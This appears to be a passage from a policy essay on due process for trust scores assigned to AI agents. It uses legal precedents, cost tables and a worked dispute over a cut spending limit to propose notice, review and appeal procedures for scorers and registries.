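*Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) focuses on the decision rather than on data collection. Nobody can predict which data a scorer will later find useful, so telling people what it collects doesn't protect them much. An earlier draft proposes giving people notice of a planned action and a right to check the data behind it. The draft starts from eleven elements of a fair hearing listed by the judge Henry Friendly. An unbiased decider, a record, a statement of reasons and access to the evidence carry over well to automated decisions, but calling witnesses doesn't. More serious decisions, such as those about health, would require more procedure than decisions about advertising.

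The draft also argues for separating the people who write the rules from those who apply them and those who judge complaints. But Crawford and Schultz would have outside reviewers examine only whether the procedure was fair, not the result. That review isn't enough for an operator whose record contains a false entry even though the scorer followed the procedure correctly.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) respond to American proposals that relied mainly on audits and other system-wide controls by arguing for an individual right to contest decisions as well. An audit might find that a scorer wrongs 5% of small operators, but the audit itself might not help any of them, while a dispute can help one operator without revealing the pattern. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* adds the idea of a group right to contest AI systems, which would suit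 cases where a faulty rule costs thousands of operators a few dollars each.

Several proposals from 2026 address a different problem: proving that a person authorised an agent. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he lists three requirements: a verifiable identity, defined limits, and actions that trace back to a person who can withdraw permission. The list doesn't include an appeal for an agent that meets all three and is still refused.

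Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, can carry evidence of authorisation from one company to another. According to Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), the protocol doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long each company must keep the evidence. Fortune (2026) points out that each company can verify only its own part of a purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Those records would help an operator answer a false report, provided the scorer had to look at them.

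### Three decisions that need different procedures

The three factors justify very different treatment for a website that slows an agent down, a payment network that cuts a small firm's spending limit, and a shared registry that lists an operator as malicious. Suppose 5% of each kind of decision are wrong and human review would catch every mistake. The other figures in the table are also invented.

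| Decision | Harm if wrong | Average benefit of a review | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing an agent for a minute | $0.10 | Half a cent | $2.50 |
| Cutting a spending limit | $300 | $15 | $10 |
| Listing an operator as malicious | $50,000 | $2,500 | $500 |

The benefit is the harm multiplied by the 5% chance of a mistake. The Court said that financial cost alone doesn't determine how much procedure is due, so this calculation is only a guide.

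When a website slows an agent down, human review of that decision would cost 500 times what it was worth. The website should instead tell the agent how long to wait, which web servers can already do with a standard response, and the restriction should end automatically. If the website slows the same agent every day for months, the harm adds up, and the operator should be able to dispute the underlying rule once.

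The network should cut an agent's spending limit immediately and review the decision quickly if the firm objects. If it held a hearing first, a thief who had taken over the agent would keep spending in the meantime. Reviewing only the disputed cuts also prevents more harm per dollar than reviewing all of them. If 40% of disputed cuts are wrong, a $10 review prevents $120 of harm on average.

Listing an operator as malicious can shut it out of every shop that uses the registry. The June 2026 version of Hood's draft advises relying parties to treat a score of 0.00 like the web response "410 Gone", which normally means a page has been permanently removed.

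The draft of *Big Data and Due Process* cites two Supreme Court cases about public lists. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), due process protected a woman whose name officials had posted as an excessive drinker, because the posting stopped her from buying alcohol. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), it didn't protect a man whom police had included on a flyer of "active shoplifters", because the flyer damaged his reputation but took away no legal right. A registry formally resembles the flyer, since each shop makes its own decision, but it works more like the posting if the shops' software automatically refuses every listed operator.

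Before listing an operator, the registry should send it the evidence, allow several days for a reply, and have someone who took no part in the investigation decide. A real attacker could use those days to do more damage, so for an attack in progress, the registry could add an entry at once, label it as unproven, and let it lapse after 72 hours unless someone outside the investigation extends it.

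Tomašev and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on human organisations, which suggests that no single level of oversight suits every task. They also warn that a person can oversee only so many agents before tiredness causes mistakes. The same is probably true of people who review disputes, so a promise of human review means little unless each reviewer's workload is limited.

### A disputed spending limit, step by step

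In the earlier example of Sharif's draft, a small business's purchasing agent had a score of 65 and could spend $1,000 at a time. Suppose the payment network's scorer now deducts 10 points for a failed identity check and another 10 because a supplier reports an unpaid $900 order. The score falls to 45 and the limit to $100. The deadlines and amounts that follow are suggestions.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the scorer cuts the limit and tells the owner. Two minutes later, the agent tries to place a $400 order, and the network refuses it with a machine-readable message. The message names the scorer and gives a case number, the two reports and their dates, the current limit and an address for disputes.

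The scorer could extend Loosemore's idea of receipts to refusals by signing the message, so that the business can later prove what the scorer told it. The message could leave out the thresholds that trigger an alarm. Citron and Pasquale doubted that openness would help people game credit scores, because a good credit history is expensive to fake. However, a good record for an agent can be very cheap to fake.

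The agent's software disputes both reports within seconds, and the scorer's software rechecks whatever it can. It sends the agent a new challenge, which the agent signs correctly, and finds that the earlier signature came from someone else's key, so it restores 10 points. This recheck should be able to clear a report but not uphold one permanently, because the software can't determine whether the business owes a supplier $900.

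The score is now 55, which still means a limit of $100. While the dispute is open, the scorer lets the agent spend up to $400 per order and $2,000 in total, but the owner must confirm every order above $100 on their own phone. Loosemore recommends a fresh "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible. This confirmation would also stop someone who had stolen only the agent's key.

Credit card law has a precedent for this temporary treatment. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets a cardholder withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The cardholder doesn't have to contact the merchant first, according to Redo's *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*. Likewise, the business in this example shouldn't have to argue with the supplier before disputing the report.

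Temporary relief can mislead people if the notice is unclear. In *Krieger v. Bank of America* (2018), the bank credited a customer's account for a disputed $657 charge and told him it considered the matter resolved, pending "additional information". More than a month later, it billed him for the charge again. The scorer should therefore say that the $400 limit is provisional and when it will end.

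A member of staff has until Wednesday evening to decide. She asks the supplier for the signed order and gives it one working day to answer. If the supplier doesn't reply, the report stops counting, as an unverified entry would under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The supplier replies that the order came from another firm with a similar name. She deletes the report, and the agent returns to a score of 65 and a limit of $1,000. Sharif's 14-day wait doesn't apply, because the agent is only regaining a level it should never have lost.

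According to Redo, card issuers have 30 days to acknowledge a dispute and up to 90 to resolve it. Three days is realistic here because the reviewer needs only one document from one supplier. Tracing disguised traffic through a cloud company could take weeks, and the provisional limit would have to last as long.

The scorer then sends the correction to every relying party that received the lower score and asks them to lift any block that resulted from that score.

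Suppose instead that the supplier had insisted the debt was real and the reviewer had agreed. The business could then take the case to an outside body. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model, because it lets users take a platform's decision to a certified dispute body that normally has 90 days to rule. The platform doesn't have to obey the ruling, but an outside body for trust scores should be able to order the scorer to correct a false record. Each shop could still decide whether to accept the agent.

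| Step | Closest precedent | What is new here |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with reasons | Credit notices; platforms' statements of reasons; error codes in Sharif's draft | A signed message that software can read and answer |
| Instant recheck | Sharif's identity challenge, which doesn't serve as a review | Using it to reverse a penalty |
| Provisional limit | Withholding a disputed card charge | A spending cap and the owner's confirmation |
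| Human review | Complaint procedures under the Digital Services Act, which can't be wholly automated | A deadline of days |
| Correction to relying parties | Credit bureaus' notices to recipients whom the borrower names | Automatic notices to all recipients |
| Outside appeal | Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act | A ruling that binds the scorer |

### What overturn rates can tell an outsider

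An obvious way to judge such a procedure is to count how often appeals succeed. In *Mathews*, Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, while the government cited 3.3% for the same benefits system.

The figures differ mostly because they cover different groups. Officials eventually reversed 12.2% of all decisions to deny benefits. They made about three quarters of those reversals at the first stage, called reconsideration, which took a median of two months. Later reversals made up 3.3% of all denials. The 58.6% figure covers only people who lost at reconsideration and appealed again.

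If these figures describe the same group, then out of every 1,000 people who lost their benefits, about 89 won at reconsideration. About 56 others appealed further, and 33 of them won. A lawyer can truthfully say that most people who appealed further were right, or that only one person in 30 needed to. We can't tell from either figure how many of the other 855 had a good case but gave up.

Some reversals may also have reflected new evidence rather than earlier mistakes. People could submit new evidence at any stage, and officials arranged a fresh medical examination in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. The Supreme Court treated the reversal rates as relevant but not decisive.

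Rulings by the EU's outside dispute bodies need the same careful interpretation. Users choose which cases to bring, and a platform may lose because it didn't send its evidence, so a high overturn rate doesn't mean the platform gets most of its decisions wrong.

A scorer's overturn rate could rise because it treats complainants badly. Suppose 100 operators have valid disputes and 100 have invalid ones. One scorer's instant recheck fixes 80 of the valid cases, and the other 120 operators appeal. The outside body finds for the 20 with valid disputes, so the overturn rate is 17%. Another scorer fixes nothing and makes appealing so tedious that only 12 operators persist, 10 of them with valid cases. Its overturn rate is 83%, but only 10 errors are corrected, compared with 100 under the first scorer.

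An outside body could compare scorers fairly by checking a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody disputed. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports likewise included people who had not complained.

### Floods of disputes and abuse of the provisional limit

If software can file a dispute within seconds, a dishonest operator can file thousands. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a commercial AI platform began to file them. Some of the new objections may have been justified. The published cases involve people, campaigns and professional representatives who use AI. Loosemore found no flood of disputes from agents acting on their own, but says that organisations should prepare for floods from both groups.

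If each review takes ten minutes, a scorer needs about 17 hours of staff time a week to handle 100 disputes and about 83 hours to handle 500. The instant recheck would settle some of these without staff, and the scorer could decide all disputes about the same report together. It could also allow only one open dispute per report and require new evidence to reopen a closed dispute.

The Digital Services Act lets a platform warn people who often file clearly unfounded complaints and then temporarily stop processing their complaints. A scorer could do the same if it applied the rule to verified operators, since an operator could easily escape a ban on one agent's name. But Equifax's handling of repeated disputes shows the danger of such rules, so the scorer should count a dispute as unfounded only after someone has properly examined it.

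The provisional limit gives operators another reason to dispute true reports. The Court foresaw this problem in *Mathews*, reasoning that if benefits continued until the hearing, most people due to lose them would ask for one, and the government would rarely recover the money.

Suppose the provisional limit saves an honest firm $300, while a fraudster spends the full $2,000 and never pays. If a fraudster files one of every ten disputes, the nine honest firms save $2,700 in total and the network loses $2,000. If fraudsters file two of the ten, the savings fall to $2,400 and the losses rise to $4,000. The provisional limit is worthwhile only if fraudsters file fewer than about 13% of disputes.

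Lowering the cap to $1,000 would raise that figure to 23%, if the honest firms still saved as much. The owner's confirmation stops thieves but not dishonest owners. The scorer could therefore offer the provisional limit only to operators with a verified identity and some paid orders, and only once every few months. A new business would get less protection, but it could pay in advance for orders above $100.

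### Small scorers and competing scorers

A start-up with three employees can't staff an appeals department. Citron and Pasquale suggested applying their rules on data gathering only to firms with data on more than 2,000 people, though they were open to a different number. The Digital Services Act also exempts most small companies from its rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement.

The number of refusals that result from its scores would be a better threshold for an agent registry than the number of agents, because a list of 50 malicious operators could do great harm if thousands of shops used it. The scorer would need the shops to report those refusals, though. The reviews needn't be expensive. If 2% of 2,000 agents had a dispute each year and each review cost $10, the total would be $400. The software, the records and the outside body would cost much more, so small scorers would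 probably have to share them.

Competition between scorers is unlikely to make these procedures unnecessary. Hood expects several scorers to rate the same agent, with each relying party choosing which to believe. A scorer that made too many mistakes would then lose customers, but its customers are the shops, and they rarely find out that an agent they refused was honest.

If operators chose the scorer instead, they would favour whichever gave them the highest score. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Shops could respond by accepting scores only from strict scorers, but those might be the ones that wrongly mark down the most agents.

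Using several scorers can help if each makes different mistakes. Suppose two scorers each wrongly fail 5% of good agents and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A shop that accepts an agent if either scorer passes it will refuse only 0.25% of good agents, but it will accept 9.75% of bad ones. If the shop requires both scorers to pass the agent, it will refuse 9.75% of good agents and accept 0.25% of bad ones. It could instead send an order to an employee when the scorers disagree, which would happen for 9.5% of agents.

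In practice the scorers' mistakes would often be related, because they may buy data from the same websites. If one website blames the headphones agent for a stranger's scraping and sells that report to both scorers, the scorers will agree and both be wrong.
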